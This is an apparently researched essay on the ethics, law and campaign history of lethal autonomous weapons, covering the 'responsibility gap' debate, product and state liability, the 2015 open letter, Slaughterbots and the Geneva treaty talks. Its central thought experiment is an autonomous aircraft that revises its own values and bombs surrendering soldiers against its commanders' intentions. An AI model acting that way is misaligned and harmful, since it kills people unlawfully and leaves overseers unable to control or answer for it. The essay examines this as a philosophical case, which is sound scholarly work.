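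Arkin's software also asked someone to accept responsibility before a mission, but Champagne and Tonkens thought this did not address Sparrow's question. Sparrow was asking about a robot that could reject its rules, and Arkin had limited what his robot could choose.

Suppose a president signs and the aircraft then bombs the surrendering soldiers. Punishing her is no longer unfair in the way Sparrow feared, because she knew the terms, but it is less clear that she deserves punishment. A navy may end a captain's career over a sailor's crime, but a court does not convict the captain of it just because he was in command. If the president is guilty of anything, it is sending out a machine she knew might commit a massacre, and she would be guilty of that even if she had not signed.

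The signature would still be useful, because a leader who expects to go to prison for a robot's crimes will ask for more tests. Champagne and Tonkens suggested asking serving officers whether they would sign, and thought the answers might be enough to stop development. Their proposal weakens Sparrow's claim that holding an officer responsible must be unfair to her, but it does not show that anyone is guilty of the decision to bomb. The signer could not tell the families why the aircraft killed their relatives, only why she sent it.

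### Whether commanders escape blame

Other critics denied that the people behind the aircraft were innocent. Marcus Schulzke, a political scientist, argued in 2013 that officers, officials and developers share responsibility for what autonomous weapons do, because they decide how the weapons work and set the limits on their use.

Simpson and Müller attacked Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers. They accepted that children sometimes kill without anyone being fully responsible, as when two ten-year-old boys murdered the British toddler James Bulger in 1993, assuming that the boys' parents could not have foreseen it. War is different because an adult arms the child. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in and around Uganda and made them fight, and Simpson and Müller held Kony and his adult lieutenants responsible for the resulting killings. Even when the task is legitimate,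 it is negligent to give dangerous tools to someone not competent to use them, as when a parent gives a learner driver the car keys and stays at home. Simpson and Müller thought senior officers and politicians would be answerable for a nearly autonomous robot for the same reason.

How much blame this puts on a commander depends on what she could expect. An officer whose aircraft had spared every surrendering soldier in years of realistic trials would be far less to blame than Kony, who wanted unjust killings. But Sparrow's aircraft can revise its own values, and an officer who knows that also knows it might stop behaving as it did in the trials.

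Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, asked who bears the blame that a human soldier would normally carry for the final decision to kill. His main example was Steven Green, an American private in Iraq who took part in the rape and murder of a fourteen-year-old girl and shot her parents and her six-year-old sister. The Army had waived its rules on criminal records to enlist him. Before the murders he told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis. Schieman concluded that the officers who left him armed were also to blame, however guilty Green was himself. In his view a commander who uses a weapon that has no moral understanding is in a similar position, because she judges whether and where it is fit to kill. Sparrow had worried that blaming the officer was unfair, and Schieman replied that she was to blame even if it was.

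The case also illustrates Sparrow's concern that nobody could be held responsible for a killing by a robot. A court sentenced Green to life in prison, and the officers' negligence was a separate wrong. If a robot had done the killing, the officers might still have been negligent, but nobody would have stood trial in Green's place. The officers would not be more to blame just because nobody could be blamed for the killing itself.

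Schieman argued that a weapon bears no share of the responsibility. This is convincing for a weapon such as Captor, an American naval mine of the late 1970s that released a torpedo when it detected what it classified as a Soviet submarine. The mine could not judge whether the country was at war or whether sinking the submarine mattered, so officers made those judgements when they decided where and when to lay it. Schieman wanted commanders to treat more capable weapons somewhat like teenagers, whom the law allows to do some adult things within limits. The US Navy already does this with Aegis, its system for defending ships against aircraft and missiles. The Navy generally reserves fully automatic fire for last-ditch defence and has a person decide whether to engage more distant targets.

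There is no responsibility gap for weapons like these, as Sparrow accepted. Commanders who sent his imaginary aircraft would be to blame for sending it. He could also accept this, since he allowed that people who create the circumstances of a crime share some responsibility for it, but part of the blame would still fall on no one.

### Deaths for which nobody is to blame

Simpson and Müller also asked whether someone must be to blame for every wrongful death. If a bridge collapses in a flood that engineers expect only once in 300 years, it may be nobody's fault, because the money needed to make the bridge stronger could do more good elsewhere. They called the reliability that people may reasonably demand of a machine or structure its "tolerance level". For some products, a single failure doesn't show whether they meet that level. If an anti-malarial drug may cause hallucinations in no more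 than one patient in a thousand, one hallucinating patient does not show that the drug is unacceptable. The company may owe the patient compensation, but it isn't to blame for selling a drug whose benefits justify the risk.

Simpson and Müller applied the same scheme to robots. Officials are to blame if they fail to regulate the weapons, engineers if they build below the required standard, and commanders if they use a weapon outside its approved conditions. If everyone does their job and a robot still kills a civilian, nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller accepted this gap and argued that it is tolerable if the risk is fair.

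Fairness is harder to establish than it is for a bridge, because the civilians did not agree to the robots and the robots protect somebody else's soldiers. To show what a fair risk looks like, Simpson and Müller compared policies for a population of 20 million people, taking the first two from the philosopher James Lenman:

| Policy | Each person's risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 | 40 |
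| E | 1 in 1 million | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the rest | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E but is objectionable, because it makes a million people less safe so that the others can be safer. G benefits everyone, though unequally. H is fairer than G and results in the same number of deaths. Simpson and Müller thought robots were like G, because the army's own soldiers face no risk and the civilians on the other side face less than before. They thought H was impossible because no technology would share the remaining risk equally.

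Let *r*₁ be a civilian's risk of being unjustly killed by an army made up only of people, and *r*₂ the risk from an army that also uses robots. Simpson and Müller set two conditions:

- *r*₂ < *r*₁
- *r*₂ must be as low as is technologically feasible.

The second condition is stricter than the one for bridges, which nobody builds to be as safe as technology allows. But the choice of *r*₁ favors robots, because it leaves out remotely controlled weapons, as Arkin's comparison does, and assumes that the war would happen anyway. If a government attacks only because robots make attacking easier, the civilians' risk without robots would have been close to zero. Simpson and Müller acknowledged this as a serious objection that their argument did not address.

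Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, objected that nobody yet knows how to set a standard of reasonable care for systems whose behaviour emerges from learning and from many people's work. They also worried that a standard of "technologically feasible" would leave the decision to engineers. Courts judging medical negligence have moved away from relying only on doctors' opinions, partly because a profession can be too easy on itself.

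Simpson and Müller's tolerable gap applies to machines that pursue ends fixed by their programmers, which they say include automated elevators. Their argument is therefore a good reply to Matthias, whose elevator causes losses that are nobody's fault but are acceptable if the risk is fair. Sparrow's surrendering soldiers pose a different difficulty, because his aircraft did not malfunction. The Gradient pressed this point by imagining a battalion so well trained that it meets both conditions. If one of its soldiers commits a war crime, people still ask whether she is to blame, and the battalion's excellent record does not settle that question. Nor would a good record settle it for a machine that really chose to kill.

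### Tool, agent or something in between

In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, Robillard claimed that a weapon is either a genuine agent or an institution in physical form, which leaves no room for the middle position Sparrow described. In *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong* (2017), he spelled out the consequences for blame. If the weapon is not an agent, responsibility falls on the people who helped cause the harm, according to what they knew or should have known and whether they could have acted differently. If none of them could have foreseen the harm, the deaths are an accident like any other equipment failure. If the weapon is an agent, it bears responsibility in proportion to its autonomy, and reprogramming it or sending it to war could be a serious wrong.

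Robillard doubted that the weapons were agents. He saw no moral difference between software and an office full of workers carrying out the same set of collective decisions. He also thought talk of a gap was dangerous, because designers and officers who believe the machine acted alone have less reason to examine their own mistakes.

In the case of the surrendering soldiers, this means investigators should examine the test reports, the orders and the people who wrote the software's goals, which seems right for any existing weapon. But the middle position is coherent. A dog that bites a child in some sense chooses to bite, yet it is not guilty. Like Sparrow's child soldiers, it can choose without understanding moral reasons, so his aircraft is at least conceivable. The example also counts against Sparrow, since people readily hold owners responsible for what their dogs choose to do.

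A reader commenting on Robillard's post argued that even if some people are always responsible in principle, the chain from programmers to trainers, commanders and politicians may be so long that in practice nobody can work out how much blame each person deserves. This gap depends on records and on how armies organise their work, rather than on the nature of the machine.

The Gradient's essay accepted that a future robot could be an agent and argued that people could then blame the robot. A soldier who feels guilty learns from other people's criticism. A robot might similarly have "machine guilt", an internal state that represents that an act was wrong and how wrong it was, and makes the robot revise its judgements, without the robot needing to feel pain. On this view, blame serves partly to mark an act as wrong and partly to get the wrongdoer to acknowledge it, so a robot that could respond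 in this way would deserve blame. Destroying or disabling it could also express condemnation and teach other robots, much as punishment does with people.

People may be willing to treat robots this way. In an experiment the essay describes, a robot called Robovie wrongly told players that they had lost a game. Afterwards, 65 per cent of them held it accountable to some degree, while nobody held a vending machine accountable.

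This shows that Sparrow was too quick to treat suffering as essential to blame. It offers less to the families of the dead. If the army told them that the aircraft had received criticism and updated its judgements, they would probably think it had just been repaired. Champagne and Tonkens had already objected to reprogramming on these grounds, since it prevents the next massacre without punishing anyone for the first. Blaming the robot could also suit the officers who launched it. Sparrow's argument holds unless somebody builds a machine that understands why shooting prisoners is wrong.

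### What the law can reach

A criminal conviction usually requires proof of what the accused knew or intended. An officer who launches a robot to kill prisoners is as guilty as if he had shot them himself. But Sparrow's officer did not intend to kill prisoners, so a prosecutor would have to turn to command responsibility, the doctrine that makes superiors criminally liable for failing to stop or punish their subordinates' crimes.

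The doctrine's best-known case is that of Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general whom the United States executed after the Second World War for failing to stop his troops' atrocities in the Philippines. Schieman took from it the standard that a commander answers for what he should have known. The First Additional Protocol is narrower. It holds superiors responsible if they "knew, or had information which should have enabled them to conclude" that a subordinate was committing or was going to commit a breach, and did not do everything feasible to prevent or punish it. An officer who never asked for a robot's test results might be liable under the Yamashita standard but not under the Protocol, because he had no such information. National laws also differ, and Schieman noted that the American military code has no specific provision for prosecuting commanders in this way.

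Human Rights Watch argued in *Mind the Gap* (2015) that command responsibility would seldom work for autonomous weapons, because the doctrine presupposes that a subordinate has committed a crime, and a robot without intentions cannot commit one. A commander also cannot punish a robot and, as the group had argued in 2012, might not foresee its unlawful acts. In reply to the 2012 report, Michael Schmitt had already argued that anyone who programs a robot to commit war crimes is guilty of them, and that a superior who knew or should have known about the programming is also liable. Both sides could agree about deliberate misuse, but they differed over how serious the remaining cases were.

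If the aircraft bombs surrendering soldiers for the first time, after good tests and with no warning signs, a court might have nobody to convict. If the army studies the recording and then sends the same aircraft out unchanged, the officers who saw the recording know something nobody knew the first time. The legal gap is widest for the first crime of its kind. Legislators could narrow the gap by criminalising the use of a weapon after reckless or inadequate testing, though this would punish the recklessness rather than the killings.

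Civil courts can award compensation without finding anyone guilty of a crime. Under product liability law, a manufacturer must often pay for injuries caused by a defective product even if it was not careless. But survivors would have to prove that the aircraft was defective, even though it may have worked as designed, and the evidence would be in secret software. American law also protects many military contractors who build what the government specified. Human Rights Watch considered these obstacles too great for most victims. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci added that rich companies can treat damages as a business expense, and that deciding who pays still leaves open the question of who is responsible.

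State responsibility avoids most of these problems. Under international law, a state is responsible for violations by its armed forces even if nobody can identify a guilty soldier, and the First Additional Protocol requires it to pay compensation where appropriate. In 2016 Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, proposed extending this into a law of "war torts", under which states would pay for serious violations by their autonomous weapons without proof of anyone's fault. Of the legal remedies, this best fits Sparrow's aircraft, because it applies regardless of who decided on the bombing. But victims can rarely sue a foreign state themselves, and making the state pay does little to deter individual officers.

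### Four kinds of gap

Some of these disagreements arise because writers mean different things by "responsibility." Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguished four responsibility gaps. The table gives their definitions but uses Sparrow's aircraft as the example instead of the cars and clinics they used.

| Gap | What is missing | Sparrow's aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone it would be fair to blame | Nobody intended or could have foreseen the bombing |
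| Moral accountability | People able to explain their actions to one another | The officer cannot tell the families why the aircraft attacked |
| Public accountability | Officials able to explain themselves to a public body | An inquiry cannot examine the contractor's software |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to fulfil it | The engineers leave surrender to the army, and the army assumes they have dealt with it |

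Matthias and Sparrow wrote mainly about culpability. The other gaps do not require an artificial agent, or even a machine that learns. In a large bureaucracy, so many people contribute to a decision that often nobody can explain it. Opaque software makes this worse, as do contracts that keep it secret. Closing one gap may also leave another open. An officer who accepted responsibility in advance can be punished, but she may be no better able to explain the attack.

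Santoni de Sio and Mecacci thought a commander would be culpable if he knowingly used an unpredictable system and it unlawfully killed innocent people, provided he had enough knowledge and training to understand its limits. This is a strong reply to Matthias, because an officer who cannot predict what a weapon will do may still know that he cannot, and that is a reason not to launch it. The reply does not apply to an officer wrongly assured by the manufacturer or his superiors that the weapon is predictable.

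Their remedy was to design the whole arrangement of people, machines and rules so that the gaps do not open. They used a version of meaningful human control that Santoni de Sio had developed with Jeroen van den Hoven, which sets two conditions:

- Tracking: the system must respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and to the relevant facts around it.
- Tracing: for each relevant action, at least one person in the chain of design and use must understand what the system can and cannot do, and must know that others may legitimately hold her responsible for it.

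A weapon could meet both conditions without a person approving each shot, if it operated in a simple enough environment. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci doubted that present-day battlefields were simple enough, or that a learning system able to reprogram itself would qualify. Sparrow's aircraft would fail both conditions. Their approach therefore supports his conclusion about machines like the one he imagined, but leaves room for more limited ones.

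### Too many people answerable

Kiener argued in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that AI produces too much responsibility instead of too little. He meant answerability, the duty to explain and justify oneself to the people one has harmed, which is different from deserving blame. On his account, a person is answerable for a harm if she caused it and already had a duty to guard against it, even if she did everything right.

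His model was a lorry driver, imagined by the philosopher Bernard Williams, who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Nobody should punish the driver, but it would be callous of him to tell the parents that the death was bad luck and had nothing to do with him. He owes them an account of what happened and an assurance that he was driving with care.

Kiener then considered a self-driving car. Carol, an engineer, designed software that speeds up when the sensors detect a clear road but sometimes mistakes a short gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip poorly on wet surfaces. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither decision alone would have caused the crash, and Kiener regarded both people as answerable for the whole of it. Each person's answerability does not shrink when more people share it, so testers, regulators and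 consultants who contributed may have to answer as well.

Kiener wrote about cars, but his account extends to the bombed soldiers. The officer, the programmers and the officials who approved the aircraft all contributed to the deaths and had a duty to guard against unlawful killing. Each would owe the families an explanation even if the machine made the final choice. Explaining meets part of Sparrow's demand for respect better than punishment does, because a person who comes forward to explain herself acknowledges that the dead mattered.

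She can also say, truthfully, that she did her best and that the failure was beyond her control. Kiener thought this could be enough from the lorry driver. After a deliberate massacre, the families would probably find the same statement evasive if it came from a dozen officials, and each official could add that the others knew more. Kiener recognised that so many answerable people would be hard to deal with in practice. Their answers would also be of little use unless the aircraft had recorded what it detected and why it attacked.

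## 2015–2017: Researchers worried about existential risk join the campaign

In February 2013, Human Rights Watch was looking for scientists to support its new campaign and e-mailed Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Russell had co-written the leading textbook on artificial intelligence and worked for more than ten years on verification for the nuclear test ban treaty. Even so, the request puzzled him, he recalled in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an essay for Issues in Science and Technology. The e-mail warned that robots without compassion might shoot children playing with toy guns.

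Russell joined the campaign mainly for a different reason. He belonged to a group of scientists and technology entrepreneurs who worried about existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, and counted advanced AI among them. From 2015 this group gave the campaign famous names, some money and a new main argument, which was that autonomous weapons would let a few people kill enormous numbers of others cheaply. Many of them worked through the Future of Life Institute, which the physicist Max Tegmark and several colleagues had founded in 2014.

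### A million drones in a container

Russell gave two slightly different accounts of how he reached this argument. In an interview with Zeta Alpha, he mentioned radio-controlled quadcopters he had bought for his children in China, which were an inch across and cost about $2.50. He remembered telling Human Rights Watch that he disagreed with its arguments but would support a ban, because such machines could become weapons of mass destruction. In his essay, he recalled first suggesting a code of conduct for programmers and deciding only over time that the focus on accidental targeting was a mistake. He had settled on the new argument by 2015, when he spoke as an expert at the UN talks in Geneva.

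Russell told the diplomats that a weapon needs only the kind of autonomy a chess program has. Programmers do not choose the program's moves, which depend on positions nobody has seen before. Unlike Sparrow's argument about responsibility, Russell's did not require a machine with something like beliefs and values of its own.

Russell also thought the weapons could be built soon. Human Rights Watch and a group of Nobel Peace Prize winners said armies could develop them within 20 to 30 years, while his robotics colleagues said 18 months at most. A self-driving car must almost never make a mistake, but an army can accept a weapon that works 80 per cent of the time and send three of them. If their failures are independent, at least one will work 99.2 per cent of the time.

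Russell described a quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish, carrying three grams of explosive, which could kill a person at close range. He estimated that a shipping container could hold a million of them. That estimate is high, since even a forty-foot container would leave about 67 cubic centimetres for each drone, with no room for packaging. His argument would still hold with a tenth as many, because none of them would need a pilot. An attacker could program a swarm to kill all the men and boys aged 12 to 60 in a city, or all members of an ethnic group. The attacker could also increase the number of dead gradually, without crossing an obvious threshold as the first use of a nuclear weapon would.

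Russell made a similar case in a May 2015 comment in *Nature*. He expected physical limits on range, speed and payload to constrain the weapons more than any weakness in their software, and he wanted scientific societies to take a position on them.

Sharkey had objected that robots could not tell a child from a soldier, and Arkin had answered that one day they would. Russell instead worried about weapons that identified people very accurately for someone who wanted to massacre them. Arkin's ethical governor offers no protection against this, because the weapon's owner would control the governor's rules.

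Russell chose the argument, which appealed to governments' self-interest, partly because he doubted that moral appeals would sway governments that distrusted one another's morals. American biologists had warned President Johnson in 1966 that biological weapons would become cheap and widespread, and President Nixon renounced them in 1969 after concluding that they would make the United States less safe. But the American and British delegations in Geneva disliked Russell's talk, and the ambassadors who liked it came from Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela.

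### The open letter of July 2015

The proponents decided that presentations were not enough. GBH (2015) reported that Russell had the idea for an open letter, which the institute helped organise. Russell and Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, announced it on 28 July 2015 at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Buenos Aires. Walsh told Communications of the ACM (2015) that the letter was meant to help the UN talks progress.

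The signatories put one question above the others: whether to start a global AI arms race or prevent one. Their reasoning, in the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), runs as follows:

1. Engineers can build these weapons within years, not decades.
2. If any major military power pushes ahead, a global arms race is virtually inevitable.
3. The weapons need no expensive or rare materials, so every significant military power will mass-produce them cheaply, and they will become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow".
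4. They will then reach the black market, and through it terrorists, dictators and warlords.
5. They suit assassination, the control of populations and the killing of particular ethnic groups.

The signatories concluded that a military AI arms race would not benefit humanity, and called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". They excluded cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones from the proposed ban. They also feared that AI weapons would cause a public backlash against their field.

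The letter does not mention responsibility for war crimes or whether robots could obey the laws of war. The signatories acknowledged the familiar arguments that autonomous weapons could save soldiers' lives but also make war easier to start, then turned to the arms race. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Autonomous weapons, civilian safety, and regulation versus prohibition* described the letter as echoing what the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had argued since 2013. The letter shared the campaign's demand for a ban, but much less of its reasoning.

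The second step is the weakest. Major powers do not race to build every weapon that one of them develops, and the letter offers no evidence that a race is "virtually inevitable". The fourth is stronger, because small arms have spread this way. But rifles spread partly because they are simple and last for decades, whereas a defender might be able to jam or catch a small drone.

The letter's signatures attracted more attention than its reasoning. Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, counted more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other people among the signatories at launch. Russell later gave the totals as 4,667 researchers and nearly 27,000 others. The researchers included fourteen current and past presidents of professional associations. Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Jaan Tallinn also signed, and CSER's *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015)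 named them among the co-founders and advisers of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

The institute was also paying for research. An earlier open letter on making AI safe had led to almost 40 funded projects by July 2015, according to 33rd Square's *AI Weapons* (2015), and Musk had provided most of the money. Most of the projects were not about weapons, but one grant, for work on meaningful human control, went to Heather Roff, who had applied the phrase "responsibility gap" to autonomous weapons.

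### Where the early critics agreed and differed

The first generation of critics welcomed the newcomers. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015) publicised the letter on the day of its release, and ICRAC told its readers about it. Ten days later Peter Asaro (2015), one of ICRAC's founders, used the newcomers' language in an essay titled *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction*. He opened it with the seventieth anniversary of the atomic bombings, although he had based his earlier case on the need for human judgement.

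This change was consistent with ICRAC's existing views. Altmann had warned about arms races and unstable borders from the beginning, but those arguments had received less attention because the Campaign emphasized civilians. Mark Gubrud, a physicist and ICRAC member, complained in IEEE Spectrum's *Why Should We Ban Autonomous Weapons?* that people had debated law and morality while neglecting the danger of an AI-powered war. Wallach (2015), in *Ensuring Human Control Over Military Robotics*, likewise wanted people to consider how the weapons would change war as a whole instead of taking the objections one at a time.

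The two groups disagreed about what was wrong with the weapons. Asaro would have objected even to a single robot lawfully killing one enemy soldier, whereas Russell's main argument was about very large numbers of weapons. Russell mentioned the accountability gap only as one legal argument among others, and he included the reply that whoever launches the attack can already be held responsible for negligence.

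The new publicity also prompted opponents of a ban to speak out. Jai Galliott, an Australian robotics researcher who had supported ICRAC and the Campaign early on, announced his change of mind in *Why we should welcome 'killer robots', not ban them* (2015). Arkin called a ban "premature" in an article that Georgia Tech (2015) posted on its website. In a counterpoint printed with Communications of the ACM's *The Case for Banning Killer Robots*, he insisted that he was not in favour of lethal autonomous weapons. He still opposed a ban because he hoped the technology could save civilians, an argument that does not address attackers who want to kill them.

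### Ackerman and the replies

Within days, Evan Ackerman, an editor at the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, published the best-known reply to the letter. His first claim, as Vice's *Or Maybe We Shouldn’t Ban Killer Robots* summarised it, was that a ban would mean nothing to people who wanted to build the weapons. He argued that since nobody could prevent armed robots from existing, engineers should make them ethical. A robot's sensors, he said, could detect whether a person had a weapon, was pointing it and had fired it. Gizmodo's *Why the Argument Against a Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Falls Flat* quoted at length his comparison of such robots with self-driving cars. He argued that a car 5 per cent safer than a human driver would be worth using even if it sometimes crashed, and that if robots could reduce casualties, people might be obliged to develop them.

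Russell, Tegmark and Walsh replied in the same magazine, asking how anyone could enforce a rule that every enemy's weapons must be ethical if governments could not enforce a ban on making the weapons. This is a strong objection, because Ackerman assumes responsible owners when he hopes for ethical robots but irresponsible ones when he doubts that a ban would work. The comparison with cars has the same problem, since nearly everyone who buys a car wants it to avoid pedestrians, but some people who buy weapons want to kill civilians. Russell later added that robots more accurate than today's drones could still cause more civilian deaths if more groups used them, more often and against different targets.

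Ackerman's doubt about enforcement is still harder to answer. Patrick Lin, who had led the Navy's study of robot ethics, told Gizmodo that he sympathised with a ban but found it hard to imagine how one would work, since almost any AI research could help an army. Walsh, replying to Galliott in The Conversation, pointed out that bans on landmines and chemical weapons had limited their use even though some states never joined and others cheated. A contributor to IEEE Spectrum thought that past successes did not show this ban was plausible, because too many other bans had failed.

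Walsh also had trouble separating offensive weapons from defensive ones. When Galliott pointed out that navies already used the Phalanx gun, Walsh replied that it was defensive and that the letter covered only offensive weapons. But to prove that robots could already kill without human intervention, he cited South Korea's border sentry, which is also defensive. Whether a weapon is offensive or defensive often depends on where an army puts it, so moving it can change its category.

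### The founders' letter and the Asilomar principle

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a conference at Asilomar, California, where AI researchers and others agreed on 23 principles for developing AI. The eighteenth was that an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons "should be avoided". It was not binding and did not mention a ban, but it put weapons on the same list as the long-term dangers of AI. Most of the other principles concerned AI in general, including the safety of systems far more capable than people.

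Walsh organised a second open letter, this time from founders of robotics and AI companies. He released it on 21 August 2017, when a new group of government experts was due to hold its first meeting in Geneva. The UN had cancelled the meeting because a few states had not paid their contributions. IEEE Spectrum counted 116 founders from 26 countries at the launch, and UNSW's *Open Letter to UN* later counted 137 from 28. The signatories included Musk, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind, and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Until then only one company, Canada's Clearpath Robotics, had formally called for a ban.

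The founders' letter does not contain the word "ban", although most reports described it as another call for one, as did the institute's own announcement, *Leaders of Top Robotics and AI Companies Call for Ban* (Conn, 2017). The founders asked governments to "find a way to protect us all", to prevent an arms race and to protect civilians, and they offered technical advice. Fortune (2017) traced the demand for a ban to the accompanying press release. A founder who favoured strict regulation instead of a ban could have signed the letter without contradiction, so it is weaker evidence of support for a ban than the headlines suggested.

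### "Slaughterbots"

Russell found that journalists kept illustrating the subject with the Terminator, which made people think the danger was a conscious machine that hated humans. With money from the institute, he and a group of film-makers produced a short film, *Slaughterbots*. In one storyline, the head of an arms company demonstrates a tiny quadcopter and explains how to use it in selective mass attacks. In the other, unknown attackers use such drones to kill members of the US Congress and university students in several countries.

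The film premiered at the weapons talks in Geneva in November 2017 and soon had millions of views online. Russell recalled that many of his AI colleagues thought its sales pitch was real. The Russian ambassador angrily called it science fiction and said that such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. Campaigners had given roughly the same forecast before Russell joined them.

Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had led the group that drafted the Pentagon's 2012 directive. He did not dispute that engineers could build the drones. In a critique for IEEE Spectrum he argued that the film's story also required four other things:

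- governments would mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction
- nobody would have an effective defence
- governments could not keep the drones away from terrorists
- terrorists could organise large, coordinated attacks.

Scharre thought these assumptions ranged from questionable to fanciful. Russell, Tegmark, Conn and the physicist Anthony Aguirre, another of the institute's founders, replied in detail. Scharre thanked them for the reply in CNAS's *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018).

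Events have since partly supported each side. Russia and Ukraine have produced small attack drones in enormous numbers, so mass production was less far-fetched than Scharre thought. But people steer most of those drones, the main targets are soldiers and vehicles, and both armies have adapted with jammers and nets. Russell's argument does not depend on terrorists building an arsenal themselves, since a government could carry out a massacre or sell the weapons to someone who would.

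If scale is the main danger, a much narrower treaty might be enough. In late 2019 Tegmark invited supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons to his house in Boston, where they considered banning only those below a minimum weight and explosive payload. Under such a ban, major powers could keep autonomous submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft. The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 had set a precedent by banning explosive projectiles under 400 grams. The Berlin statement of 2010 had also proposed a minimum size for armed machines, but in addition to a ban on autonomous ones.

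This compromise would abandon what Asaro and Heyns cared about most. A large autonomous tank would still decide whom to kill, and it would be no clearer who was responsible for its mistakes. Russell thought such a treaty better than nothing but far from ideal, because letting machines decide to kill would become widely acceptable and manufacturers would keep pressing for smaller weapons. Robert Trager, in *Deliberating Autonomous Weapons*, suggested nonproliferation instead of a ban, because major powers would not give up weapons that mattered to them. That would keep the weapons from some of the buyers Russell feared but leave the great powers free to race to build them.

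### Do these weapons matter for existential risk?

Some people who worried about existential risk thought their colleagues were wasting their time. Even a massacre by drones would fall far short of human extinction, and other dangers, such as engineered diseases or uncontrolled AI, seemed worse to them. On a forum for effective altruists, who look for the causes where money and work do the most good, Bogosian rejected the argument that sparing soldiers makes war more likely. He wrote that by the same logic, armies should also give up body armour and medics.

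Aguirre answered such doubts for the institute in late 2020, five years after its first weapons letter. The first of his three reasons to care was mass killing. He assumed that each drone cost $100, that half of them failed and that delivery doubled the cost, or $400 per death. Killing 100,000 people would then cost $40 million, far less than developing a nuclear weapon.

One sceptic replied that drones at that price could fly only about 100 metres, that people would hear the first explosions and stay indoors, and that the attack would end when the batteries ran out. These are good reasons to doubt that a terrorist could kill a city's population from one container, but they apply less to a state that could afford better drones and release them from many places.

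Aguirre's second reason was that the weapons could make a great war more likely. Suppose that a war fought by soldiers kills *N* of them and has a probability *P*₁ of leading to a nuclear war that kills *M* people. Replacing the soldiers with robots saves *N* lives but changes the probability to *P*₂. The change costs more lives than it saves, on average, if:

(*P*₂ − *P*₁) × *M* > *N*

If *M* is a billion and *N* is 50,000, an increase of one in 20,000 would cancel the benefit. Aguirre thought an increase likely, because each side would want its robots to be fast and hard for the enemy to predict, and such robots could react to one another before any person could intervene. The sceptic replied that a clash in which few people died would be less likely to escalate. *P*₂ would then be smaller than *P*₁, and the calculation would favour robots. He came to accept, however, that the risk of nuclear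 escalation mattered much more than lives saved directly. The formula shows that the most important question is how robots would change that risk, but nobody can measure a change of one in 20,000.

The third reason was precedent. With autonomous weapons, governments already face secrecy, military interest, races between rivals and systems that nobody can fully predict, and they would face the same problems in trying to control very advanced AI. Most AI researchers oppose an arms race in these weapons and the public dislikes them, so Aguirre thought they offered military powers the easiest chance to practise cooperating. The institute made a related point in a 2021 podcast, *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms*, which presented governing weapons as a way to set norms for AI in general.

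Critics doubted that the practice would carry over to advanced AI. The sceptic asked what anyone had learned from the landmine treaty that would help, and Aguirre answered that the biological weapons treaty was a better comparison. Other readers feared that a badly designed treaty would turn AI companies against regulation. One pointed out that farm machinery firms, delivery companies and universities were developing the same navigation software, so a ban might only delay the weapons. Aguirre replied that there was a huge difference between amateurs adapting such software and major powers competing to build the best weapons.

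The argument from precedent also implies that if weapons are the easiest case, failure to agree on them is a bad sign for harder ones. By 2020, governments had been talking in Geneva for six years without agreeing on a treaty.

More recent work has supported Aguirre's concern about war more than his hopes for a ban. Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report* treats military AI as a neglected influence on great-power war and nuclear stability. In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024), Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues argued that the subject had lately received little attention compared with superintelligent AI, although the danger from weapons is nearer and requires fewer assumptions. But they thought the weapons were already too common and too useful for states to accept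 a ban, and recommended limits on use, development and autonomy instead.

The Future of Life Institute still works on the subject, though much of its public campaigning is now about AI in general. Reuters reported in May 2025 that the institute had tracked about 200 autonomous weapon systems deployed in Ukraine, the Middle East and Africa. In May 2026 the 2015 letter was still open and had 34,378 signatures, slightly more than the 31,810 listed for the institute's better-known 2023 letter, which called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems.

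## 2014–2026: Treaty talks, human control and weapons in use

Arkin and Sharkey, who had disagreed in print for years, spoke on opposite sides at the first Geneva meeting in May 2014. Arkin asked the diplomats to consider the civilians whom better machines might save. Sharkey answered that no computer could reliably tell who was a lawful target. The meeting was informal and had no power to make decisions, and two more like it followed. In December 2016, at one of the convention's five-yearly review conferences, the diplomats set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts and gave it ten days of meetings for 2017, as Stop Killer Robots (2017), the coalition behind the Campaign, recorded. Any member state can take part, and most of the "experts" are diplomats speaking for their governments. Like the convention itself, the group decides by consensus.

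### Meaningful human control

Negotiators needed a standard that did not depend on predicting how capable machines would become. Article 36 had offered one in 2013, when it pressed the British government to commit to "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. Many delegations took up the phrase in 2014, and governments could endorse it without agreeing on what it meant.

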